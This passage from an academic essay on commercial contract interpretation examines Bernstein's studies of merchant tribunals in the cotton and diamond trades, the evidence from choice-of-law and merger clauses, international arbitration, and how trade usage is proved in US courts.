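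The damages rules were simple and not very generous. When a seller failed to deliver, the buyer received the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus a penalty of half a cent a pound. To fix the market price, the buyer obtained three genuine offers for the same quality on the same terms and used the lowest. Suppose a mill had contracted for 100,000 pounds at 70 cents a pound and then received offers at 80, 82 and 83 cents. It would recover $10,000 for the price difference and a $500 penalty, but nothing for a week of idle looms. In a 1996 case, a buyer claimed $158,500 for such losses, and the arbitrators awarded none of it.

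The market-price formula let both sides work out the likely award as soon as a deal failed, so they had less reason to arbitrate. The injured firm also did not have to disclose its profit margins or its other customers.

### A custom that lost to a rule

A 1956 Board of Appeals award shows how the arbitrators handled custom. A mill had bought cotton from an area known as Group B. It argued that, by precedent and established custom, mills buying Group B cotton understood that it would be compressed (pressed into denser bales). The seller relied on the contract, which made the purchase subject to the Southern Mill Rules.

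The arbitrators accepted that custom plays a part in any transaction, but they ruled for the seller because the parties had definitely agreed to the Southern Mill Rules, one of which covered density. They did not find that the mill had invented or misdescribed the custom, because its existence made no difference once a rule covered the point. A court following *Nanakuli* could have asked whether the custom merely qualified the density rule, and might have left the answer to a jury.

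An argument based on custom could succeed when nothing in writing covered the point. In a 1935 dispute, neither the contract nor the trade rules defined "Western Growth", so the board relied on trade custom to decide what the term meant.

Few opinions mentioned custom. The board issued 42 opinions between 1929 and 1951. Four of them mentioned custom, and custom helped to decide two. The Memphis exchange issued 91 opinions between 1944 and 1991, of which three mentioned custom and two gave it some weight.

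These counts may understate its influence. Some opinions only announced the result, and Bernstein acknowledges that expert arbitrators may have taken context into account in ways too subtle to detect. She also asked ten merchants who had served as Memphis arbitrators what they would do if two firms had always behaved differently from their written contract. Seven said they would still apply the relevant trade rule, two would follow the informal understanding, and one said it would depend on who the parties were.

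The arbitrators sometimes regretted the results. In a 1987 case the board thought its own decision so unjust that it added a non-binding recommendation that the seller give the buyer an offset, as many other sellers in the market were doing at the time. The arbitrators evidently knew of this practice and approved of it, but would not order it. This is strong evidence for Bernstein's view that merchants can separate good commercial behaviour from legal duty, although it comes from a single case. The board was less strict in 1990 and 1996, when it decided that both sides had handled a deal badly and should share the blame.

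### Favours and reputation in the cotton trade

Cotton firms did many things for each other that their tribunals would not have required. A merchant would delay delivery to a mill that was short of warehouse space, or ship early to one that was running out of cotton. One merchant told Bernstein that mills with a reputation for refusing such requests paid much higher prices.

As with the lame horses, such favours were safer to grant because the tribunals would not turn them into duties. In Bernstein's example, a mill manager still in the office on a Friday evening can unload a late truck without giving anyone a right to late unloading. This saves the merchant from paying the driver to wait all weekend.

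Patience also made sense because cotton deals often went wrong for reasons other than cheating, such as bad weather, storage problems and transport delays. In a 1995 case, the seller changed the payment schedule many times, and the buyer missed the new dates, before the dispute went to arbitration. Bernstein found similar concessions in many of the Memphis files. The files show that firms made concessions under a formalist system, but not that they would have made fewer under the Code. Testing that would require records from a comparable trade that used the courts.

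When a dispute did reach the Board of Appeals, the parties' relationship had often ended. Bernstein classified 54% of the Board's cases from 1975 to 1996 as clearly between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again, usually because of insolvency, closure, retirement or a change of control. Another 18% arguably belonged in that group, and the remaining 27% were mainly factual disputes about late payment or delivery. These figures fit her claim that arbitrators mostly apply end-game norms rather than the relationship-preserving norms of daily trade, but the sample is only 28 cases, so the 54% represents about 15 disputes.

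Firms usually obeyed the awards because their future business depended on it. The Memphis exchange and most shippers' associations could expel a merchant who did not pay, and they publicised expulsions widely. Three banks provided most of the finance for all but the largest merchants, and they considered reputation when setting interest rates. In practice, a merchant who had gone bankrupt had to repay other members in full before an association would readmit him, even if a court had cancelled the debts. The mills' association did not expel mills, but when a mill ignored an award, merchants soon refused to sell to it, charged it more or demanded cash in advance.

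These sanctions took account of circumstances that the arbitrators left out. The rule on damages treated honest mistakes and deliberate breaches alike, but one merchant who had been through two arbitrations responded to them differently. He said nothing afterwards about a party who had delivered late without understanding how much it mattered, but he warned people about another who had been looking for a loophole to avoid a loss. A court that copied only the cotton tribunals' way of reading contracts would lack the informal system that punished bad faith.

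That informal system took work to maintain. The Memphis exchange had sponsored a debutante ball, golf and domino tournaments and a large annual carnival, and the regional associations still made their conventions family events. As older social ties weakened, the trade relied more on circulars naming firms that defied arbitration awards and on confidential reports about firms' honesty and finances.

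### Diamonds

The diamond trade also kept its disputes out of court, but its arbitrators worked very differently. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, then the largest American diamond exchange, with about 2,000 members. Dealers had to bring their disputes with other members to the club, which received about 150 complaints a year. Compulsory conciliation settled most of them, and 30 to 40 a year went to judgment. Members elected the arbitrators from among themselves for two-year terms.

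The club had precise rules for making a contract. A dealer who said "mazel u'broche", a Yiddish phrase for luck and blessing, made a binding deal without signing anything. A buyer could also make an offer by sealing the stone in an envelope, writing the terms on it and signing across the seal. Unless the envelope stated otherwise, the seller had until one o'clock the next day to accept.

In many disputes, the arbitrators applied a remedy set out in the club's rules or a well-known trade custom. They said that in complicated cases they relied on trade custom, a little common sense, some Jewish law and, last, ordinary legal principles. They had no general formula for damages. They examined the stone, considered the circumstances and used their business experience, and they could add punitive damages or order a donation to charity. When one dealer wrongly accused another of stealing a stone,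 they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

The diamond trade's arbitrators published no reasons and did not have to make findings of fact, so the trade does not support the claim that merchants prefer formal rules. Its arbitration is closer to what Llewellyn wanted from merchant experts.

In one case a dealer sold a stone without telling the buyer that it had undergone a new treatment to hide its flaws. He said he had not known about the treatment and had no reason to suspect it. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because few people had heard of the process and a careful dealer would not have thought to ask. By the end of the case the treatment was so well known that they meant to fine later offenders heavily. They were applying a standard of ordinary care that changed with the trade's knowledge. A written rule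 could have required sellers to disclose all treatments, but a rule that anticipated when a dealer should suspect this treatment would have been harder to write.

Dealers complained that the results were unpredictable and that arbitrators tended to split the difference, which gave them a reason to settle. Several foreign exchanges had begun to publish the principles behind their decisions in new kinds of cases, without naming the parties, and some New York members wanted to do the same. These complaints show that dealers valued predictability, but not that they wanted arbitrators to ignore custom, because an exchange can publish a principle that rests on custom.

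In 1992, Bernstein suggested that parties are more likely to avoid legally enforceable contracts when courts refuse to interpret agreements in light of prevailing custom. She did not treat courts' use of custom as a reason merchants avoided them. She also thought that the club's arbitrators would apply custom more predictably than a judge who had to choose between opposing experts.

Diamond dealers had other reasons to avoid the courts. A case could take up to three years in New York, and a dealer with little spare cash might have to stop trading while he waited for his money. Dealers also wanted to keep their business secret, and the club did not disclose a dispute if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, it posted his picture in the clubroom and told the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. The club could also suspend or expel him, and the arbitrators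 sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could exclude an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community.

Barak Richman (2006) attributes the diamond trade's unusual structure to the danger of selling on credit. A buyer can easily hide a very valuable stone or carry it abroad, yet the trade is more efficient if independent dealers can sell to each other on credit. Richman argues that the need to make buyers pay explains the trade's family businesses, close ethnic community and preference for private enforcement. If he is right, dealers would have reason to avoid the courts even if judges interpreted every contract perfectly. The existence of a private tribunal is therefore weak evidence about which method of interpretation a trade prefers, and how its arbitrators treat custom is much better evidence.

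### Trade rules as custom written in advance

The grain and cotton tribunals fit Bernstein's argument far better than the diamond club does, but Kraus and Walt dispute what the grain evidence means. They argue that the grain association already wrote the trade's practice into its rules, so an arbitrator who applies the rules strictly is still applying custom. The association described its rules as designed to "reflect trade practice".

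Trade rules matter for the choice between methods of interpretation because a formalist judge with none to consult would give a grain contract its ordinary English meaning. Grain arbitrators have several sets of rules written by and for people in the trade, and the parties do not have to copy any of them into their contract.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 contracts, written trade rules could combine the drafting cost of contextual reading, $50 per contract, with the 10% error rate of formalist reading. With 20 disputes and a loss of $20,000 per error, the total would be $90,000, compared with $150,000 for contextual reading and $240,000 for formalist reading. The trade could spend up to $60,000 on writing rules and running a tribunal before contextual reading became cheaper. Merchants' choice of such a system would therefore not show that they prefer formalist reading by a court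 that lacks those rules.

The argument is weak in that associations also wrote rules to change a trade's practice, and arbitrators apply a rule even if practice has changed since the association adopted it. Changing the rules can be slow. An official of the cotton merchants' association wrote in 1952 that changing the Southern Mill Rules usually took at least a couple of years, because mills and merchants both had to agree. If mills did expect compressed bales, the 1956 density award would be hard to describe as custom applied in advance.

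Kraus and Walt's argument also cannot explain why the arbitrators were reluctant to consider how the firms in a dispute had treated each other. An association can write down a practice that the whole trade shares, but it cannot know in advance that one mill will let one merchant deliver late every spring. Bernstein's view that firms want to be free to do favours without creating duties explains this reluctance much better. The grain and cotton tribunals are therefore stronger evidence against the Code's reliance on the parties' past conduct than against its reliance on trade usage.

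### Johnston's comment on the cotton study

Johnston (2001), in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?*, admired the cotton study but thought it lacked a baseline. Custom appeared in three of 91 Memphis opinions, but Bernstein did not report how often it appeared in a similar sample of court decisions. Most commercial disputes outside cotton also end without a lawsuit, so the small number of arbitrations does not show that the cotton system worked better. Bernstein's later study of court cases cannot supply the baseline, because she selected cases in which someone had raised trade usage.

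Johnston accepted that formal rules could help merchants build reputations, but offered his own explanation of how. Suppose a mill could gain $100 by falsely complaining that a delivery was of poor quality. If arbitrators reliably detected and punished such complaints, even a dishonest mill would avoid making them, so merchants would learn nothing about its character. If the rules leave small abuses unpunished, a mill that still complains only when it has good reason shows that it can be trusted. A trade may therefore want its arbitrators to ignore some bad behaviour they could easily identify. The rules must still cover serious breaches, because a firm that is about to close has little reputation to lose.

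This works only if other firms hear about the abuse and can respond. Johnston argued that cotton and diamond merchants could do so because each trade had long been a fairly closed group, and expelled members lost unusually good profits. In a large competitive market, a firm that cheats one buyer can find another who has never heard of it, or move to a different line of business. Formal rules do little to support reputation there, so he thought courts had good reason to require commercially reasonable conduct if they could verify it accurately. A monopolist can also ignore its reputation, since its customers have nowhere else to go.

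He nevertheless agreed with Bernstein about the parties' past conduct. Neither a judge nor an expert arbitrator can reliably tell what two firms privately understood by a series of concessions, and he thought the Code encouraged firms to invent claims about them. He disagreed with her mainly about norms that a whole trade shares and an outsider can check.

Johnston also inferred that an industry just like cotton would already have its own tribunal, so an industry without one must differ in some important way. This is less convincing, since firms may stay with the courts only because nobody has organised an alternative. He called his larger claim, that most disputes under the Code come from markets unlike cotton, a theoretical conjecture. He had no data on what share of sales are between firms that know each other's reputations.

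### Why formal rules may suit these tribunals

Bernstein warned about applying the grain findings elsewhere. In the last part of her 1996 study, she considers why the association's approach suits grain and feed disputes particularly well, and stresses the type of transaction and the institutions around it. Dealers who trade by standard grades can express most of what matters in a few words.

The grain trade had to create that convenience. Johnston, drawing on the historian William Cronon, recounts that American grain once travelled to market in sacks that kept each farm's crop separate. Railways and grain elevators then mixed the crops together, which gave farmers an incentive to bulk out their wheat with rye and chaff. The Chicago Board of Trade responded by imposing standard grades. Other trades might also become better suited to formal rules if they standardised their goods, but a court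 cannot do this for them during a lawsuit.

The arbitrators' expertise also makes formal rules work better. A cotton merchant can apply a short rule about quality because he knows what to look for in a bale. Bernstein notes that such experts can settle many facts more accurately and cheaply than a judge or jury. Firms can therefore include contract terms that depend on facts too expensive to prove in court. They would not get this benefit from a generalist judge, even one who read the contract just as strictly.

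Merchant tribunals have a further reason to be strict, because their arbitrators work in the trade and may favour a friend or their own side of the market. The cotton board removed the parties' names from the evidence, but its arbitrators still knew which party was the merchant and which was the mill. Bernstein suggests that clear rules make bias easier to notice and help honest arbitrators resist pressure. Judges seldom have business ties to the firms before them, so public courts may not need to be as strict.

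## Whether other businesses prefer formal rules

Grain and cotton merchants trade standard goods under written rules and know a good deal about each other. Benoliel (2017), in *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts*, objects that their tribunals may be a poor guide to what firms want in industries such as health, construction, energy and information technology. Supporters of formalist reading have therefore looked for a preference for formal rules in large companies' contracts, especially in the clauses that specify which state's law applies.

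They treat these clauses as evidence of a revealed preference, which economists infer from what people choose instead of what they say. The inference holds only if a firm can get either method of interpretation and courts honour its choice. The firm must also choose before a dispute arises, and because it prefers the method itself, not for another reason such as price.

### New York and California

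In *The Flight to New York*, Eisenberg and Miller (2009) studied 2,882 contracts that public companies attached to reports filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002. The sample covered twelve types of contract over six months and mergers over seven months. These were important deals, so the parties probably negotiated them carefully. They chose New York law in 46% of the contracts and Delaware law in 15%. They chose California law in less than 8%, although Schwartz and Scott note that California ranked second to New York in commercial activity, measured by the parties' places of business.

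In *Bargains Bicoastal*, Miller (2010) compared the contract law of New York and California. He found that New York enforces bargains strictly and rarely lets a party rewrite a deal afterwards, whereas California is more willing to change a deal for reasons of fairness, morality or public policy. He concluded that the "revealed preferences of sophisticated parties" support formalist rules. Schwartz and Scott cite the result in support of their own theory but call the evidence as a whole "sketchy".

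The companies chose before any dispute and could have picked either state, but it is much less clear that they were choosing a method of interpretation. Benoliel points out that the two states also differ on duress, mistake, unconscionability (a court's power to refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms) and several other doctrines. Joshua Silverstein, a critic he quotes, counted roughly seventeen differences in Miller's comparison, only one of which was contract interpretation. A lender with no opinion about trade custom might avoid California because it fears a judge will strike down a harsh clause.

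New York's large share is also weaker evidence of a preference for formalism than it seems. Most states favour the written words in their general contract law, so most firms that wanted only formalist reading could have chosen their own state's law. Something else must explain why so many chose New York. California's small share is more informative because California is the leading contextual state. Researchers could test whether firms choose a state's law for its method of interpretation by comparing how often firms in the few contextual states and firms in the formalist states reject their home state's law. If both groups rejected it equally often, the method of interpretation would probably have little to do with the choice.

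The study is even less relevant to sales of goods. New York has adopted Article 2 of the Code, so a company that chooses New York law for a sale of goods also gets the Code's rule on trade usage. Eisenberg and Miller found that New York law was most dominant in financing contracts, which Article 2 does not generally cover, though it was also the most common choice in most other types of contract.

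Some firms may have wanted New York's courts more than its law. But only 39% of the contracts specified where the parties would litigate, and 41% of those named New York, or about 16% of the whole sample. (Schwartz and Scott, citing an earlier draft, give 41% as the share of all contracts.) Even if every contract that named New York's courts also chose its law, these would make up only about 35% of the contracts under New York law. These figures weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because precedents from experienced commercial judges are useful in other states' courts too.

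New York also competes with other states to attract contracts, as Miller and Eisenberg (2009) describe in *The Market for Contracts*. Its General Obligations Law lets parties to a sufficiently large contract choose New York law even if the deal has no connection with the state. Below the statutory threshold, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ, a court may refuse to enforce the choice if there is no real connection. Two companies from different states that want neutral law for a large contract can therefore rely on New York's with some confidence, whatever they think of its approach to interpretation.

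Habit may also matter. Coyle and Weidemaier, in *Interpreting Contracts Without Context*, describe choice-of-law clauses as standard wording that lawyers often copy wholesale from other agreements. Coates (2012), in *Managing Disputes Through Contract*, found that the dispute-resolution terms in merger contracts from 2007 and 2008 were strongly correlated with the experience of the parties' law firms, and with the target company's industry, ownership and state of incorporation. Kostritsky, in *Context Matters*, reports that scholars have various theories about how much thought parties to a merger give to the choice of law. About 1,300 contracts in the 2002 sample had clauses choosing New York law, but they may represent far fewer separate decisions. Copying makes it harder to tell why anyone chose New York law, though the figures still have some value because firms might have dropped a copied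 clause that served them badly.

### The European survey

Bernstein cites similar evidence that European businesses strongly favoured English law, which she considers the most formalist law then available in the European Union. She describes the source as a study of contracts subject to arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce, but her footnote cites a 2008 presentation of survey results by Clifford Chance, a London-based law firm. A survey might show only which law businesses said they liked, rather than which law they had agreed to in their contracts.

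Businesses could also have preferred English law because they knew the language, trusted London's courts or wanted a law that was foreign to both sides. English law is also an imperfect example of formalism. In *Investors Compensation Scheme v West Bromwich Building Society* (1998), the House of Lords held that a contract means what it would convey to a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge. Judges still had to ignore what the parties said in negotiations, but they could consider much other context.

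### Counting merger clauses

Benoliel looked for more direct evidence in 1,521 commercial contracts filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. He found that 75.28% contained a merger clause, which states that the written contract is the parties' entire agreement. Such a clause usually prevents a party from using earlier promises or drafts to add to or change the contract. Benoliel focused on merger clauses because courts treat most rules of interpretation as mandatory, and he regards these clauses as the main exception.

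Benoliel also tested whether lawyers were adding merger clauses at random. He found that contracts with a merger clause were significantly more likely to include other terms that favour written communication, such as a ban on oral changes, and he takes this as evidence that the clauses were not arbitrary. But lawyers who copied a standard set of clauses from one contract to the next would produce the same pattern, so the test can't distinguish preference from habit.

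A merger clause also deals mainly with negotiations, whereas the dispute over the Code is about custom. Schwartz and Scott explain that firms exclude negotiations partly because the parties may have abandoned a tentative agreement, or because an employee may have misstated what the company was promising. Neither reason applies to a practice that the whole trade follows. Their other reason, that firms may want to keep part of an understanding out of court, could apply to custom. But under the Code's Official Comments, courts assume that the parties took trade usages for granted when they wrote the contract, so an ordinary merger clause does not necessarily exclude them. The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that large companies want to avoid arguments about negotiations, but much weaker evidence that they want to avoid arguments about trade usage.

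### Clauses that exclude trade usage

Some contracts mention trade usage explicitly. Bernstein found examples in supply contracts, sellers' standard terms, and employment and consulting agreements. Their wording varies in ways that could matter in court:

| Contract | What trade usage may not do |
|---|---|
| Alpha & Omega Semiconductor, terms of sale | Supplement or explain any term |
| Infra-Metals, terms of sale | Determine the meaning or intent of the terms |
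| Compaq and Brocade, purchase agreement (2000) | Supplement or modify the agreement |
| Philips Lighting, terms of sale | Modify the terms |
| Home Depot, consulting agreement (2002) | Modify or alter the agreement |

The Alpha & Omega clause covers both interpretation and gap-filling. The Philips clause only prevents usage from modifying the terms, so a buyer could argue that a custom explains what a term meant from the start. A judge would then have to decide how much the parties had intended to exclude. In *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, Bayern argues that courts must always begin by finding out how the parties wanted their contract interpreted, and that they need evidence of context to do so. On his view, a court may have to look beyond the text before it can give even a willing firm a formalist reading.

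These clauses are more relevant than a choice of New York law because the firms that wrote them were specifically rejecting trade usage. But nobody seems to have measured how common they are. Bernstein says they are very common on websites that sell goods at the click of a button, but acknowledges that no data are available. Benoliel's later count covers merger clauses in general, so it doesn't show how many reject trade usage.

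Even an accurate count of contracts that exclude custom would be hard to interpret. A firm that leaves out such a clause may be content with custom, may never have thought about it, or may doubt that a court would honour the exclusion. A firm that includes one may not care much about it, since adding a sentence to a standard form takes almost no effort.

Large manufacturers provide somewhat better evidence, because they spend money making their written terms clear. John Deere has an 88-page quality manual that forms part of all its supplier contracts, and it runs online seminars to explain the main points. Caterpillar offers suppliers a course on the terms of its purchase orders. Bernstein notes that some of Deere's requirements restate international standards, so the company writes down some practices even though its industry has already codified them. These firms buy from suppliers around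 the world. Learning the customs of every supplier's market would be very expensive, and adapting to all of them would undermine the standard procedures the firms use to save money.

This shows only what the buyers want. A small parts maker may accept Deere's terms because it needs the order, even if it would rather have a court consider its trade's customs. Website terms have the same limitation, since the seller writes them and the buyer usually cannot negotiate. A clause negotiated by two firms of similar size would be better evidence of what both sides preferred.

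Preferences may also vary from term to term. In comments on an early draft of the Code, Llewellyn wanted courts to respect the terms parties had actually bargained over and to look to fair trade usage for the rest. Bernstein suggests a similar compromise, in which courts would exclude usage on price, quality, quantity, payment and delivery time but could still consider it on other matters. A firm that wants this compromise cannot show this by choosing between New York and California.

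### International arbitration

The main opposing evidence comes from Drahozal's *Commercial norms, commercial codes, and international commercial arbitration* (2000), a reply to Bernstein's grain study. Companies from different countries often agree to send their disputes to private arbitrators instead of either country's courts. Drahozal examined the rules of the institutions that administer these cases, the national laws that govern the arbitration, and the arbitrators' awards.

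He argued that international arbitration resembles a court more closely than a grain tribunal does, because the arbitrators may know little about the industry in dispute. They therefore have more to learn from trade usage than a grain merchant would. Arbitral institutions also compete for fees, countries for cases to host, and arbitrators for appointments. If most companies disliked having arbitrators consider usage, an institution could attract business by telling its arbitrators not to.

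Drahozal found that the International Chamber of Commerce's rules required arbitrators to take account of the contract and the relevant trade usages in every case. Many other leading institutions had similar rules, and national arbitration laws increasingly included the same requirement. Arbitrators also relied on usage and good faith in their awards. He concluded that consulting trade usage probably does more good than harm when generalists decide a case, but he called his evidence "far from conclusive". He summarised the awards but did not report how often usage decided the outcome.

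An arbitrator instructed to take account of usage must still decide how much weight to give it, and could decide that the written contract prevails. Companies also have other reasons to arbitrate, such as privacy or distrust of the other side's courts, so agreeing to the arbitration rules does not show that they wanted the rule about usage.

Companies may also have had little choice about usage rules. Gélinas (2015), in *Toward a Transnational Law of Trade Usages?*, observes that virtually all commercial arbitration instruments now require arbitrators to consider trade usage. A company's choice among the major institutions therefore doesn't show whether it wants usage considered. Still, these rules have survived competition, which is modest evidence that companies don't strongly object to them.

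In these cases, "usage" sometimes refers to general legal principles or written rules. In a survey of International Chamber of Commerce awards, Gélinas and his colleagues found that arbitrators invoked trade usage when they wanted to apply general principles of international contract law, even where a national law also applied. In *Trade Usages and Implied Terms in the Age of Arbitration*, Gélinas (2016) describes a 2009 award about a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The arbitrator, sitting in Cairo, treated a written code published by the Chamber as trade usage. Under that code, the bank could refuse payment if the documents departed from the required terms, unless the departure was truly trivial. This rule was strict and anyone could look it up, much like the trade rules that grain arbitrators apply. Such awards do little to support the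 practice of proving unwritten customs through witnesses.

The arbitration evidence also complicates the European findings. If Bernstein is right that those contracts were subject to arbitration at the Chamber, the companies that chose English law also accepted rules requiring arbitrators to consider trade usage. Someone could cite their choice of law as evidence that they prefer formalist reading and their choice of arbitration as evidence that they prefer custom. The simplest explanation is that they made both choices for other reasons.

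Drahozal found much less support in arbitration for relying on the parties' own prior dealings than for relying on trade usage. This agrees with Bernstein's finding that grain and cotton arbitrators resist considering prior dealings. Some sales contracts make the same distinction. Schwartz and Scott quote a 2005 contract in which Cargill's juice business bought fruit from a grower. It provides that the parties' past conduct creates no duties beyond those in the contract, but the quoted clause does not mention trade usage. Businesses outside the close-knit trades may therefore object more to a court relying on their past concessions than on the customs of their trade.

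### Asking businesses directly

Bernstein cites a survey of contract managers, published in 2012 by a professional association, which found that they regarded entire-agreement clauses as "productive in supporting successful relationships". This suggests they do not see formal contracts as a sign of distrust, but it does not show whether they want courts to ignore custom.

An experiment could separate reasons for rejecting trade usage that are hard to tell apart from contracts alone. Researchers could show purchasing and sales managers two contracts that differed only in whether a court could consult trade usage, and ask what price difference would make them switch. They could tell some managers that a jury would decide any dispute and others that merchants from the trade would. If managers rejected trade usage only when a jury would decide, they would be objecting to how courts find customs.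 If they rejected it in both cases, that would support Bernstein's view that merchants do not want their customs enforced. No such experiment seems to have been published.

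## How trade usage is proved in court

Courts applying the Code have to decide what merchants customarily do, whatever firms prefer. Kraus and Walt expected parties to prove a usage mainly through expert testimony and statistics on how often merchants follow the practice. The leading treatise on the Code likewise says that a party must usually call an expert. In her 2015 study of reported cases, Bernstein found that most parties relied instead on their own testimony.

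She began with 173 sales disputes, decided between 1970 and 2007, that a standard digest of Code cases lists under trade usage. That is fewer than five a year nationwide. She asked at least one lawyer in each case for documents, searched legal databases, and obtained court files when they cost less than $150. This gave her a substantial part of the record in 63 cases. In another 40, the published opinion described the evidence well enough for her to classify it. Her findings about proof come from these 103 cases, and she used the other 70 only to see what issues arose.

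Published opinions can omit evidence, so the 40 cases without court records might make proof look thinner than it was. Bernstein compared them with the other 63 and found no statistically significant difference in how often the main types of evidence appeared, although a test on groups this small could miss a modest difference. The disputes were mostly substantial, with more than $100,000 in 2012 dollars at stake in about 60% of the 72 cases for which she could find the amount.

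### The evidence parties offered

| Finding | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parties or their employees gave the only evidence of usage | Trials that found a usage | 68.4% |
| At least one witness from outside the parties testified | Trials that found a usage | 31.5% |
| A party offered a trade code or similar publication | Study cases | 11% |
| The court admitted such a publication | Study cases | 6% |
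| A party used statistics to show how often merchants followed the practice | Study cases | None |
| A usage claim defeated a motion for summary judgment | 17 motions opposed on that ground | 12 (70.6%) |
| An employee's affidavit was the only evidence of usage | Those 12 successes | 10 (83.3%) |

The 31.5% is an upper limit on expert testimony, because Bernstein often could not tell an expert from an ordinary witness. She doesn't give the number of trials that found a usage, but 68.4% would match 13 of 19 or 26 of 38.

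Some of Bernstein's figures also conflict. She said in her 2018 talk that "just over 50%" of these trials had no other evidence. She also reports elsewhere in the article that 38.4% of them included an outside witness or a trade code, which is too high if 68.4% had neither. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that parties often proved a usage without outside evidence.

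Outside evidence did not noticeably improve a party's chances of proving a usage. Courts found a usage in 85% of trials with only the parties' own testimony and in 73% of those with an outside witness or a trade code, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parties may hire experts mainly when the other side is likely to contest the usage, so these figures don't show that experts are useless.

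In six cases a party produced contracts from other firms. All six disputes were about whether an extra term in one side's form had become part of the deal. The software vendor in *Mortenson*, for example, submitted licence agreements from fifteen well-known developers. These showed that other developers used the disputed term, but not what share of the industry did. Trade codes may have been rare as evidence because many trades that write them also run tribunals, which keep their members' disputes out of court.

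A federal appeals court observed in 1984 that a witness who testifies to a custom is stating a conclusion, which requires more inference than testifying to the colour of someone's hair. A witness who calls a practice standard has already decided which deals to count and what they have in common. Unless the witness describes some of those deals, a jury can do little to check that conclusion.

### A used combine in Montana

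Bernstein uses the Montana Supreme Court's *Spurgeon v Jamieson Motors* (1974) to show how little evidence can be enough. Charles Spurgeon, a farmer, agreed to pay $1,700 for a combine harvester about ten years old, which the dealer promised to make "field ready". It broke down after about five acres and kept breaking down over two seasons until he returned it. The trial judge ruled for Spurgeon because the law normally implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary use. The dealer replied that, by custom, used farm machinery came without that warranty.

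Two of the dealer's employees testified about the custom. Ingeman Svendson had worked with farm machinery for forty years. When a lawyer asked whether it was customary to warrant used combines, he said "no" and nothing more about how common the practice was. Keith Jamieson described the firm's policy of splitting repair costs equally on newer used machines and giving no other warranty. When the lawyer asked whether this was "pretty much standard throughout the business in your trade", he said it was.

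The Montana Supreme Court reversed the judgment, stressing that the testimony was undisputed. It added that Spurgeon had farmed for a long time and had paid half the repair bills in the first year, which the judges considered inconsistent with a full warranty. His payments support the result better than the employees' brief answers do. But the court described cost-sharing as a practice for "late model equipment" and did not explain how a ten-year-old combine qualified. The dealer may have shared the bills only as a favour to a customer. It might also have won without proving any custom, since the written contract said that its warranty did not apply to used machines, but the court did not need to decide this.

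Thin evidence can still be accurate. If every farmer in the area knew that dealers did not warrant old combines, a short answer from an employee was a cheap and accurate way to prove it. In about three-quarters of Bernstein's cases, one side offered evidence of usage and the other objected on legal grounds to its admission. Some of those opponents may have known that the custom was real, and others may have found it too expensive to disprove. Disproving it could require evidence from dealers across a region, which few people would pay for in a dispute over a $1,700 machine.

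Bernstein measured how much evidence courts received, not how often they reached the right answer. Measuring their errors would require an independent record of what each trade did at the time, and most trades have no such record. Her study therefore undermines the claim that objective evidence keeps errors rare, but it does not provide the error rate needed for the comparison with drafting costs.

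### How a usage claim can prevent summary judgment

A party can benefit from alleging a trade usage without proving that it exists, because an employee's affidavit can be enough to create the factual dispute that rules out summary judgment. Ten claims that rested on such an affidavit succeeded, while three of the five unsuccessful claims rested on the party's own testimony. Parties with no outside evidence of usage therefore avoided summary judgment in 10 of 13 attempts.

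The judges were deciding only whether to hold a trial, so their rulings don't mean that they believed the affidavits. Bernstein probably undercounts the cases in which affidavits defeated summary judgment, because the losing party usually can't appeal such a refusal straight away, and so digests include few of these refusals.

Judges were more sceptical when the alleged usage contradicted a clause's apparent meaning. The usage claim succeeded in four of nine such motions. One court was willing to consider that "500 Gross Ton" meant up to 500 tons, and another that "March delivery" allowed delivery in late spring. Of the five claims that failed, two failed because of the contract's wording, two for lack of proof, and one on both grounds. In one of these cases, *Corestar* (2007), a federal court in New Jersey said that a party should not defeat summary judgment with only its own or its employees'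 testimony.

Parties who relied on trade usage against a contract's plain wording did better in the six interpretation cases that went to trial. In five, the courts accepted the usage or indicated that a lower court should. One of these courts decided that "shipment in September–October" could mean delivery in October and November. In the sixth case, the judge wrongly told jurors to consider usage only if the contract was unclear, and they found it clear.

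A party can also ask for summary judgment based on a trade usage. Courts granted eight of nine such requests. In six of the eight, the dispute concerned an extra term in a form, and the successful party had evidence beyond its own testimony. In the other two, the successful party had only its own side's testimony, but the opponent offered no evidence of usage. A New York court, for example, accepted an employee's statement that forty-eight hours was the customary time for rejecting goods. In the only two summary judgment cases with conflicting evidence of usage, the courts refused to decide without a trial.

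### Which terms the parties disputed

Kraus and Walt argue that usage is especially valuable for shared understandings that merchants would struggle to write down. Bernstein found no such understanding in the cases she studied. Nearly all the disputes about a contract's meaning concerned basic matters such as price, quantity, quality and delivery, and she thought the parties could easily have stated every alleged usage when they signed.

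Of the interpretation cases that went to trial, 32% involved trade terms. One party claimed that a "high-quality SEW pig" had to produce a carcass that was 51% lean. Other parties disagreed about whether "slaw cabbage" meant large cabbages or any cabbage suitable for coleslaw, and whether a "barren" mare could be one that had conceived and miscarried. A line in the contract could have settled each question. At least a third of these contracts were standard forms, where the cost of adding that line would have been spread over many sales.

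But the parties would have had to know in advance which definition they would need. A buyer who defined how lean a pig should be might have ended up in court over its age or weight. Bernstein acknowledges that the disputes that occurred can't show how many other definitions the parties would have written if courts ignored usage. Her evidence weakens the claim that custom mostly conveys things merchants cannot express, but the total saving in drafting costs remains unknown.

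There are few gap-filling cases, perhaps because firms rarely leave gaps for custom to fill, or because custom fills them so well that firms have nothing to litigate. Bernstein doubts the second explanation because merchants often fought over terms they had written down, and she sees no reason their unwritten understandings would be clearer. Her doubt is reasonable, but firms that trade regularly may also settle such questions without thinking about courts or custom.

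### How typical the reported cases are

Reported cases are an unusual sample of disputes. Parties tend to settle when the likely result is clear, a pattern that George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed in 1984. State trial courts publish few opinions, and 89% of the state decisions in Bernstein's study were appeals. Losing parties also have little reason to appeal findings of fact, since higher courts rarely overturn them.

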